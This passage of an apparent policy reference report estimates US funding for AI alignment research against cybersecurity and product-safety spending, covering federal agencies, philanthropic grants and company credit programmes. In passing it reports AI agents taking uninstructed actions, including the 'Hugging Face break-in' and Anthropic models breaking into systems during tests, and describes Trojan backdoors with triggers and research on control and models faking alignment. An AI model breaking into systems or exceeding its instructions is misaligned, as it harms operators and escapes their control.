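The center's clearest work on misalignment is a list of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It published the list on October 16, 2026, with the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government secrets, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

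The agencies defined a new kind of event, an "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's rules, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident. The Hugging Face break-in would be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident.

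An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If someone hijacks an agent with hidden instructions or plants a backdoor in it, the agencies treat its behaviour as instructed. This distinction is almost the same as the one made by the question about the adversary at the start of this reference, and federal agencies could use it to sort their own budgets.

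Many of the recommended measures are ordinary security engineering, such as giving agents as little access as possible, wiping computers after each task, and allowing network connections only to approved addresses. The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls. The guidance belongs in the strict count because its stated target is the agent's own conduct, even though a security team would carry out much of it.

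MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST plans to update its main handbook on computer security incidents. One part would cover cyberattacks involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also plans to set up an expert group on monitoring and containing AI agents. This work costs little because it consists mainly of meetings and documents, and it includes no research on why models acquire unintended objectives.

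### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lead a technology program on AI interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, would work with the Commerce Department's testing center and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The plan also recommends making these subjects a priority in the government's next strategic plan for AI research.

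Control in the plan is close to what alignment researchers call control. According to the plan, the research is needed because people often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. On that rationale, most of the proposed programme would belong in the wide count, because the military needs predictable systems whether or not their objectives are wrong. The research on control could go in the strict count if DARPA described its target as the model itself.

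The plan set no budget for the programme, and only Congress can appropriate money. The testing center's funding stayed at $10 million in the fiscal year that began after the plan came out. Readers can check DARPA's annual budget request to see whether the programme has received money. The request describes the agency's research project by project and usually gives sums for the previous, current and coming years.

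The results of some of the plan's other instructions are easier to trace. The center was instructed to evaluate Chinese models, and its first DeepSeek evaluation appeared about ten weeks after the plan. The guidance on control incidents also grew out of the plan, but took 15 months. The original instruction was much more general than the guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, quotes its aim as making sure that a failure of AI systems does little damage to essential services. After a summer in which several companies' agents acted without instructions, the agencies narrowed the focus to incidents of that kind.

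The plan also called for several agencies to organise a hackathon, a short event where researchers would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws. The tests might uncover misaligned behaviour, but three of the four areas would matter to anyone buying software.

### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computer science research at American universities. Its page *Super Intelligence* lists the aims of the foundation's AI funding as new discoveries, useful knowledge for American business and a skilled workforce. Safety has been a small part of this funding.

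The programme closest to alignment research was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the NSF opened in 2023 with a planned budget of $20 million over two years. A learning-enabled system is a system with a part that learned from data, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and its partner Good Ventures provided part of the money. The NSF announced the first grants, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023 and accepted the last proposals in early 2024.

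The NSF asked for proposals on methods of inspecting a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour that external testing would miss. A project that uses such methods to look for hidden objectives belongs in the strict count. The NSF also asked for work on keeping robots, vehicles and other systems within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions, and most of that work is ordinary safety engineering.

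The NSF also supports large research institutes, usually with about $20 million each over five years. In May 2023, it and its partners announced seven new ones, totaling $140 million. One studies how to make AI worthy of public trust, with an emphasis on the people AI affects. This work is mostly product safety. Another develops AI agents that defend computer networks. None of the seven focused mainly on misalignment, although individual researchers at any of them may work on it.

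The NSF's public award database gives the amount, dates and abstract of each grant. Searching it for terms such as "reward hacking" or "scalable oversight" and then reading the abstracts works better than searching for "alignment" alone, which gives poor results.

### DARPA and IARPA

DARPA has paid for research on making AI robust and explainable for longer than most agencies, mainly because soldiers may have to rely on the results. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to develop systems that could explain their decisions in terms users could understand, so that an analyst would know when to trust them. This was general research on how models work, so it goes in the wide count.

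Assured Autonomy, which began soon afterwards, was ordinary safety engineering that looked for ways to show that vehicles and aircraft with learning components would remain safe as conditions changed. The title of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which has also ended, could mislead anyone who sorts programmes by keyword, because the deception came from outside attackers, not the model. An attacker might, for example, alter a road sign so that a vision system misreads it. DARPA continued in the same direction in 2025 with SABER, which develops teams and tools for attacking battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. These last two programmes are cybersecurity.

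DARPA's best-known recent AI competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, was also about cybersecurity. Over two years ending in August 2025, teams built systems that found and repaired flaws in widely used software. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes, more than the full planned budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar long-range research for the intelligence agencies. In 2019 it began TrojAI, a programme for detecting "Trojans" in AI models. An attacker creates a Trojan by tampering with a model's training so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker in a photograph.

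TrojAI counts as cybersecurity because it assumes a human attacker, but there is an unusually strong case for including it in the wide count. A model with a Trojan and a model with a hidden objective of its own both pass ordinary tests and misbehave later, and alignment researchers have planted triggers in models to study that problem. The resemblance is limited because an attacker's trigger is usually a specific signal, while a misaligned model might respond to something vaguer, such as signs that nobody is watching.

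IARPA's spending is harder to check than the NSF's. The government publishes the total budget for national intelligence but keeps most of the details classified, so outsiders depend on what IARPA and its contractors choose to disclose.

### The Energy and Defense Departments

The Energy Department runs national laboratories with some of the world's most powerful computers, which could be used for alignment experiments. But its main AI effort, the Genesis Mission, is aimed at using AI in science, and the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* calls it the country's flagship programme for doing so. The mission, which the president launched in November 2025, brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the national laboratories. NIST joined through an agreement with the department that covers biotechnology, quantum science and materials design.

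The Energy Department's nuclear security agency also helped Anthropic build a filter, announced in August 2025, that recognises conversations about making nuclear weapons. This work on misuse counts as product safety. The Commerce Department's testing center is also supposed to develop and carry out evaluations with the Energy Department, among other agencies. The Energy Department's knowledge of nuclear and chemical weapons makes it a natural partner for tests of misuse, but a less obvious one for tests of misalignment.

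Apart from DARPA, the Defense Department's most relevant body is the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. It works mainly on protecting AI from foreign attackers, but it also helped write the October guidance on control incidents. Its budget is part of the NSA's, which is classified. The department also tests the AI it buys. Much of that testing resembles product safety because it looks for errors that are dangerous whatever their cause, such as a targeting system mistaking a bus for a tank.

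More of the government's AI testing may move out of public view. The Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's center to report informally to a White House office. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. An agency can more easily justify keeping secret how to attack a system than how much it spends on each purpose.

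### Pending money and the White House Accord

A bill before Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish the center in law and at least double its budget. FedScoop reported that the bill would provide $20 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that the House science committee had approved it.

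That would be an authorisation, which permits spending up to a set amount. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, and it often provides less than it has authorised. Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much was needed. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

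At a hearing in July, Obernolte cited the Hugging Face break-in and the "loss of control at OpenAI" as evidence that the center's work was urgent. Misalignment is thus being used to argue for funding a center that mostly tests for other things. If Congress gave the center $100 million and the mix of its publications stayed the same, about $12.5 million would go to misalignment on the strict count. A bill could change the mix by naming loss of control as a purpose and reserving a fixed share of the funding for it.

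Two promises in the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, fit the definition of misalignment better than anything in the testing center's task list. The companies that signed it agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to keep their AI from breaking into computer systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

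The accord signed by the president and six company executives is voluntary, and its reported terms include no federal money, which only Congress can appropriate. If the companies keep their promises, they will have to pay for the controls themselves, and probably for the auditors too. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. The force's coordination work doesn't count as spending on alignment research, though it may change what agencies fund.

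### Comparison with federal cybersecurity spending

The government spends far more on cybersecurity than on alignment research, but most of the available figures exaggerate or obscure the difference. For fiscal 2025, the White House requested about $13 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies. Most of such a budget pays for running defences, which includes monitoring networks, replacing old software and responding to break-ins. CISA alone has a budget of about $3 billion. The $13 billion request is 1,300 times the testing center's $10 million, but that ratio compares the protection of the whole civilian government with one small office that does testing and research.

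A fairer comparison would cover only research spending. Each year the White House publishes a supplement to the president's budget on networking and information technology research. It is the best public source for the size of AI and cybersecurity research because it reports them as separate categories, with figures for each agency. But comparing the two totals doesn't show how much is spent on misalignment, because the AI category also includes research on making AI more capable and on applying it to medicine, farming and many other fields.

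The NSF allows a closer comparison because it has funded both AI safety and cybersecurity research through competitive grants, mainly to universities. In 2018, it announced $78.2 million in new projects under its main cybersecurity programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. The first round of its AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, came to $10.9 million in 2023, about one-seventh as much.

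The ratio of cybersecurity to misalignment funding would be higher on a strict count, because many of the safe-learning grants concerned machines that make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions rather than AI pursuing its own objectives. If between one quarter and three quarters of the money went to misalignment, the same guess used for the companies, the ratio would be between about 10 to 1 and 29 to 1. Philanthropists also paid part of the $10.9 million, so the NSF's own contribution was smaller. However, the NSF supports some alignment research through its general computer science grants, and counting that would narrow the gap. The two sums are five years apart, and the cybersecurity programme was long-running, while Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had only two rounds of grants.

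## Grants from foundations and companies to outside researchers

Private donors pay for far more AI safety work outside the big companies than the federal government does. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is 35 times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing center. The main American funders expect to commit about $1.5 billion in 2026, perhaps a quarter to a half of it for alignment research.

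### Building a yearly total

The same grant often appears in the funder's database, the funder's announcement and the recipient's announcement, so adding up all the public figures overstates the total. Each commitment should be counted once, preferably under the donor whose money it is. For example, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. In the same month, Coefficient Giving wrote that its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The $36 million may be an earlier grant or about half of the newer one. If it is half, adding the two figures would count it twice.

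Estimating yearly spending also requires dividing multi-year pledges across the years they cover. Redwood's $70 million comes to $35 million a year, and Epoch AI's latest grant from Coefficient Giving, $68 million over three years, comes to about $23 million a year. Together they add $138 million to total commitments for 2026, but only about $58 million to a year's spending. A full spending total would also include this year's share of older grants. Those grants were generally smaller, so commitments now exceed spending.

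Regranting, in which one funder gives money to another, can also lead to double counting. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund. A total can include either the money paid into the pool or the grants made from it, but not both. Joint programmes can be counted twice too. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a collaboration with another funder, Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for policy work, and each funder could list the full sum as its own.

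Public databases have gaps as well as duplicates. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the most complete list of funders, found $287 million of 2026 grants in the two relevant parts of Coefficient Giving's database at the start of November. The foundation says it committed more than that in August. The missing grants include its largest ever for AI safety, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution.

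Some grant databases use estimates to fill such gaps. Manifund also runs Trace, a database that combines records from many funders. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of Trace's subject labels and that some of the fund totals are guesses. Trace is useful for finding grants, but a strict count requires checking the purpose of each large one.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The table gives commitments in millions of dollars. The figures for Coefficient Giving are its own, and the rest come from Manifund.

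| Funder | 2025 | Expected for 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | AI grants by donors it advises and by its own funds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Mainly extreme risks from AI, including efforts to restrict it |
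| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Mostly academic research on AI safety |
| **Total** | **456** | **about 1,534** | |

Field-building means training people, running events and helping new organisations start. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, is higher than the foundation's own because it includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The foundation's figure is a better starting point for counting alignment research, although it may leave out some policy grants. The American total excludes Macroscopic, which is often listed with these funders, because it is a Swiss nonprofit. Macroscopic expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, after about $30 million in 2025.

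Some of the 2026 figures are more reliable than others. SFF has published its recommendations for 115 grants, worth $63.1 million, though it cut the total by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it. The $200 million for Longview was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. If the foundation gives only $130 million, the total for all funders falls to about $1.4 billion.

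Older totals are now a poor guide to current spending. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to the same kinds of AI work in all of 2024, less than half of what it committed in August 2026.

### The part that goes to alignment research

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to Resolution and Redwood clearly belong in the strict count. Resolution will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, and Redwood works on control and on models that only pretend to accept their training. The two grants total at least $230 million, or 23% of the foundation's expected commitments and 15% of the American total. The true share is higher because Coefficient Giving also funds other alignment researchers. A smaller grant of $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

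The other large sums are harder to classify. Model safety is one of four areas in the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, and the work on biosecurity and cybersecurity could take most of the money. SFF's original donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, wants to fund liability laws, speed limits on AI development and certification of data centres, as well as technical controls in hardware. Most of these are policies that might reduce the danger from misaligned AI, but they are not research into how to align it. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately, and the table excludes them. They came to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

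If a quarter to a half of the American total is for alignment research, donors committed $110 million to $230 million to it in 2025 and will commit $380 million to $770 million in 2026. That share is a guess, but the two large grants already make up more than half of the low estimate for 2026. The share is unlikely to exceed one half because so much of the money is also meant for security, training, policy and biosecurity.

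Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research through *A Call for AI Safety Research*. That would be 11% of the foundation's 2025 commitments, before counting any research grants made outside the call. The low end of the range therefore looks more plausible for 2025 than the high end.

### The Alignment Project

The whole Alignment Project, led by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), belongs in the strict count because its stated purpose is to make AI systems act as people intend. The fund awarded over £27 million (about $36 million) to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The average is roughly $600,000 per project, and individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

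The fund started in July 2025 with over £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new backers. OpenAI's share was $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. This was nearly half of the new money and a fifth of the total.

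The British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, mentions support from Microsoft but gives no amount. The amount of Anthropic's contribution is also unpublished. Researchers can receive cloud computing and credits for using companies' models as well as cash, but UK AISI does not say how much of this each company provides.

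OpenAI argues that outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any company's plans, including theory that would matter if today's methods stopped working. The projects draw on fields including cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. But the $7.5 million grant is tiny compared with OpenAI's own spending. If the company spends $50 billion a year on compute, the round figure used earlier, the grant would pay for about 80 minutes of it.

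Whether the Alignment Project counts as American spending depends on whether spending is classified by donor or by recipient. OpenAI's grant is American money, but the 60 projects are in eight countries. The total is also a poor guide to future years. In February the government promised a second round, but according to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The total would be $660,000 for one year or $1.32 million for two, and neither matches the $1 million in the headline. CIFAR is one of the Canadian backers of the Alignment Project, and these projects are part of that fund, so adding the $1 million to the fund's £27 million would count them twice.

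### FAR.AI and the same dollar in several totals

FAR.AI, a US nonprofit that does technical safety research, received more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names five main supporters. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF are in the table above. The other two are Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers.

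Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to the funders' totals would therefore count much of it twice. Money that passes through an intermediary can be counted three times. Suppose an AI company gives $3 million to the AI Safety Fund, which passes it to FAR.AI for three years of work. The company, the fund and FAR.AI can each truthfully report $3 million. Adding their reports gives $9 million, although FAR.AI received only $3 million and spends it at $1 million a year.

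The purpose of the money also becomes less clear as it passes from donor to recipient. FAR.AI plans to use the funding committed to it to double its technical team from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a group on technical questions in AI policy, train at least 20 fellows a year, and run more events. Only the first of these is mainly research, and that research ranges from deception, which belongs in the strict count, to robustness, which often doesn't. A donor might record the whole grant as technical safety while FAR.AI spends part of it on workshops.

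Grants of computing power should be counted separately from cash grants. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. Projects can address alignment failures or misuse of models whose weights anyone can download. The credits can't pay salaries, and although they save the full price for a researcher who would otherwise have bought the service, they may cost the company much less to provide.

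### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for 77% of the US total for 2025 and 65% of the expected total for 2026. Its share falls largely because the OpenAI Foundation, which has ties to an AI company, has become a donor. Together the two are expected to provide more than four-fifths of the 2026 total. SFF also depends less on a separate donor than it used to, since Moskovitz is funding $29 million of its 2026 recommendations and Tallinn $34 million.

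These percentages cover specialised grants and exclude alignment research funded by ordinary university budgets. A nonprofit such as Redwood is far more vulnerable to cuts in these grants than a professor with a permanent salary.

Safety funding can also depend on AI companies indirectly. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) places Moskovitz and Tallinn among the founders and investors who are accelerating AI while paying for research on its dangers. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects that much of both men's wealth depends on AI and asks what would happen if the leading developers lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance of such a fall and thought the true figure might be higher. Another replied that safety funding might matter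 less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

Stan makes the sharper criticism that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Only Anthropic had done so by late November 2026. Stan's concern applies even if no donor interferes, because an organisation that expects its next grant to come from AI shareholders has a reason to avoid conclusions that would make their shares fall.

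FAR.AI says that having several funders helps it stay independent while it works with AI companies and governments. This protects it well against losing any one grant, but less well against a fall in AI shares, because its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, SFF and a fund backed by the AI industry.

Funders have adopted their own rules to limit conflicts of interest. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects the Alignment Project selects. That is believable for the first round, because experts had already reviewed the proposals OpenAI was paying for. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates its stake to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Manifund describes this rule as applying to investments by Coefficient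 Giving and its partner Good Ventures, so it would not cover shares that individual donors own.

The Hugging Face investigation is a useful test of what restricts outside researchers, because Redwood depends heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving and was examining OpenAI, which controlled Redwood's access to the evidence. Redwood's investigator and his METR colleagues published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. The known limits on their work came from their agreement with OpenAI, so access restricted them more visibly than funding did.

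Concentration also affects which ideas get money, whatever the donors' motives. At Coefficient Giving, a grant now usually needs approval from only the employee who investigated it and one other person, and the organization says staff time is the main limit on its work. *We're building grantmaking.ai public funding infrastructure* likewise predicts that there will be billions of dollars to give, partly from AI company employees, but too few people to judge where the money should go, especially for small projects. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Many of the others may have been weak, but with so few funders, a good idea that one or two grantmakers reject may have no other source of money.

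## What is spent on cybersecurity and product safety

The main US donors expect to commit about $1.5 billion to AI safety in 2026. In September OpenAI promised about $1 billion to a single cybersecurity programme. Donors mostly give money, while OpenAI is mostly giving free use of its own models, so the two sums aren't directly comparable. Spending on product safety is even harder to estimate because developers publish very little about what it costs them, though they publish a good deal about how they protect users.

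### OpenAI's Daybreak credits

Through its Daybreak service, OpenAI lets approved organisations use its models to find and repair security flaws. One tier, Daybreak Blue, provides the company's mainline models for common defensive work. The other, Daybreak Red, provides specialised models for riskier work, such as proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for defenders with small budgets, including water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and volunteers who maintain open-source software. The offer began in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks. The company wants recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027.

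OpenAI doesn't say how much of the money, if any, is cash. Its main product page, *Daybreak*, describes the whole sum as "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) also describes it as credit toward OpenAI's own products. Training and technical support take staff time, but OpenAI has published no breakdown.

The word "subsidized" is also ambiguous. A week after the announcement, OpenAI gave every verified government body half off the normal price of Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red stayed at full price. If a city uses $100,000 worth of Blue at that discount, it pays $50,000. OpenAI could count the $50,000 discount or the full $100,000 list price. It has not said which method it uses, or whether the government discount counts toward the billion.

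The credits also cost OpenAI nothing until recipients use them. In the form on *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI tells applicants that it guarantees neither eligibility nor funding. A small water utility may have nobody to check and install the fixes a model suggests, which is presumably why the offer includes training. OpenAI is testing the training with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of public bodies defend their networks, but has not said how many of them will take part at first. OpenAI's previous offer to water systems, made after a series of attacks on them, was worth up to $1 million.

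### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's main programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

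Many of the first participants, who included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could have covered the cost themselves. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were joining. If the credits were split equally among all 200 or so participants, each would get $500,000.

In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source software, all of it in credits (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI has a programme for the same purpose, worth $17 million in credits and direct support.

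| Commitment to outside defenders | Credits and services | Stated cash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | No figure |
| OpenAI, open-source security | $17 million | No figure |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | $4 million |
| Anthropic, open-source fund | $35 million | None |
| **Total** | **About $1.15 billion** | **$4 million** |

Anthropic's $4 million, about a third of 1% of the total, is the only amount in the table that either company clearly identifies as cash. Some of OpenAI's "direct support" may also be cash, but the headline figures still measure the price of a product far more than cash spent.

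Google and Microsoft made much larger pledges at a White House meeting in August 2021. Google promised $10 billion over five years and Microsoft $20 billion. Those pledges were for cybersecurity in general and came before ChatGPT, so most of the money had little to do with AI. They also covered both work for the public benefit and improvements to the companies' own products. Microsoft reported in early 2023 that it had sold more than $20 billion of security products and services in a year. Both companies now use AI to find flaws in software, but neither has published a figure for that work that could go in the table above.

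### Protecting a developer's own systems

Spending on a developer's own defences is separate from spending on Glasswing and Daybreak, which protect other organisations. Patching a town's water system, for example, does not protect Anthropic's models from theft.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its internal security work, such as the 18,000 security issues it fixed in its own systems, than about what that work cost. Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, a post on a personal blog, claimed that other companies had found far more issues with Claude Mythos. If finding and fixing an issue cost an average of $1,000 in staff time and compute, Anthropic's 18,000 fixes would have cost $18 million. At $5,000 each, the total would be $90 million, still much less than the estimated $360 million of compute that Anthropic's safety work used in half a year. These unit costs are only illustrations, since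 a wrong setting might take minutes to correct, while replacing a badly designed system could take months.

The cost per security review is probably falling. Anthropic has automated part of the security review of its software projects before launch, which saved its security engineers most of the time they had spent on it. Teams can now approve their own projects if Claude rates the risk as low enough, which makes the company's security depend more on a model's judgment.

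Other measures may cost more, such as Anthropic's restricted computing clusters and its replacement of outside software. The replacement is also meant to make the model weights harder to steal (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). OpenAI's reported transfer of production engineers to security would cost a great deal in salaries.

There is a stronger case for including internal security in the wide count for misalignment than for including outside defence. Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins during tests on weak operational security, and also on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Tighter controls inside the company would have limited the damage from both. Daybreak might also help against a misaligned agent, since a well-defended bank is harder for anyone to break into, but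 including it for that reason would mean including every firewall in the country.

### Security spending by businesses

Businesses spend far more on AI security than developers give away. Gartner, a market research firm, forecast in January 2026 that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would rise from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $51 billion in 2026. It had earlier forecast that all spending on information security would be about $240 billion in 2026.

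The $51 billion market category is broad and probably includes both products that protect AI and AI tools that protect other systems. For example, a bank might buy software to stop outsiders from hijacking its AI agents, and also an AI tool to spot suspicious logins. If AI had not existed, the bank might have bought an older tool to check logins. Vendors also have a reason to relabel ordinary security products as AI. The figure therefore likely overstates what businesses spend because of AI, and it covers the whole world rather than just the United States.

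This spending mostly pays for working defences, as the federal cybersecurity budgets do, so comparing it with grants for alignment research would give a misleading ratio of around 100 to 1.

### What developers disclose about product safety

The best figure for the cost of product safety comes from a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons were "close to 5 percent of total inference costs" for some models, as quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). The filters are separate models, called classifiers, that check Claude's output and stop anything dangerous. Anthropic introduced them in mid-2025 in case users found ways around Claude's own refusals.

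Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, and 5% of that is $119 million. Free use would add $32 million if it cost $640 million, Tom's Hardware's upper estimate. The total of about $150 million is probably too high for the biological filters alone, because Amodei's 5% figure applied to only some models. But Anthropic has since added filters against hacking, which the 5% did not include.

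The rough figure of $150 million for one family of misuse filters falls within the earlier guess of $90 million to $270 million for Anthropic's alignment compute in the same six months. The filters may therefore use about as much computing power as all of the company's alignment research. Unlike the cost of an alignment experiment, their cost grows with sales, because they have to run every time someone uses the model.

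For other kinds of product safety, developers mostly describe their activities rather than their spending. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) summarised a 154-page report by Anthropic on customers it had caught misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. One group had run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps. Investigating such cases takes skilled staff, but the published figures are counts of offenders and victims, and Anthropic reported only the most notable cases.

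OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 170 mental health clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Two months later it offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. This is one comparison in which alignment gets more money, since OpenAI's grant for outside alignment research was $7.5 million. OpenAI has not published what it spends on its own mental health work, which is far more than the $2 million.

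| Area | What developers have disclosed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against biological weapons | Running costs at Anthropic | Close to 5% of inference for some models |
| Investigating misuse | Selected cases at Anthropic | None published |
| Mental health | OpenAI's work with more than 170 clinicians | Up to $2 million for outside research |
| Protection of minors | Parental controls and age estimation at OpenAI | None published |
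| Factual errors | Error rates on tests | None published |

Reducing factual errors is the least likely of these to have its own budget line. Fewer mistakes make a model better, so a developer would have trouble separating spending on reliability from spending on capability.

Meta's spending is much larger because it has to police a mass audience. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that about 40,000 people at the company worked on safety and security, and that it had spent more than $20 billion on this work since 2016. The money covered ordinary security as well as content moderation, and nearly all of it was for social networks, so it doesn't belong in a total for AI. But chatbot companies might eventually spend on a similar scale if the public and regulators come to treat them like social networks.

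### Lawsuits and legal duties

Legal settlements are another cost of unsafe products, though the amounts are usually not disclosed. In January 2026, Character.AI, which makes chatbots with personalities, and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. The companies did not disclose the terms. Anthropic's much better-known $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 does not count as a product safety cost because it concerned copyright.

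A settlement is also a poor measure of safety work because it pays for harm that has already happened, and a company that had spent more on prevention might have paid less. Settlements do show that neglect can be expensive, which gives a company's lawyers an argument for a bigger safety budget.

Regulation creates some of the same pressure. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Like the state laws on frontier models, the law requires companies to report what they do but not how much they spend on it.

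### Outside defenders and outside alignment researchers

OpenAI has supported outside groups in both cybersecurity and alignment, which allows a closer comparison than most. It pledged $1 billion to cyber defenders and gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. The first figure is 133 times the second, but that ratio needs two corrections.

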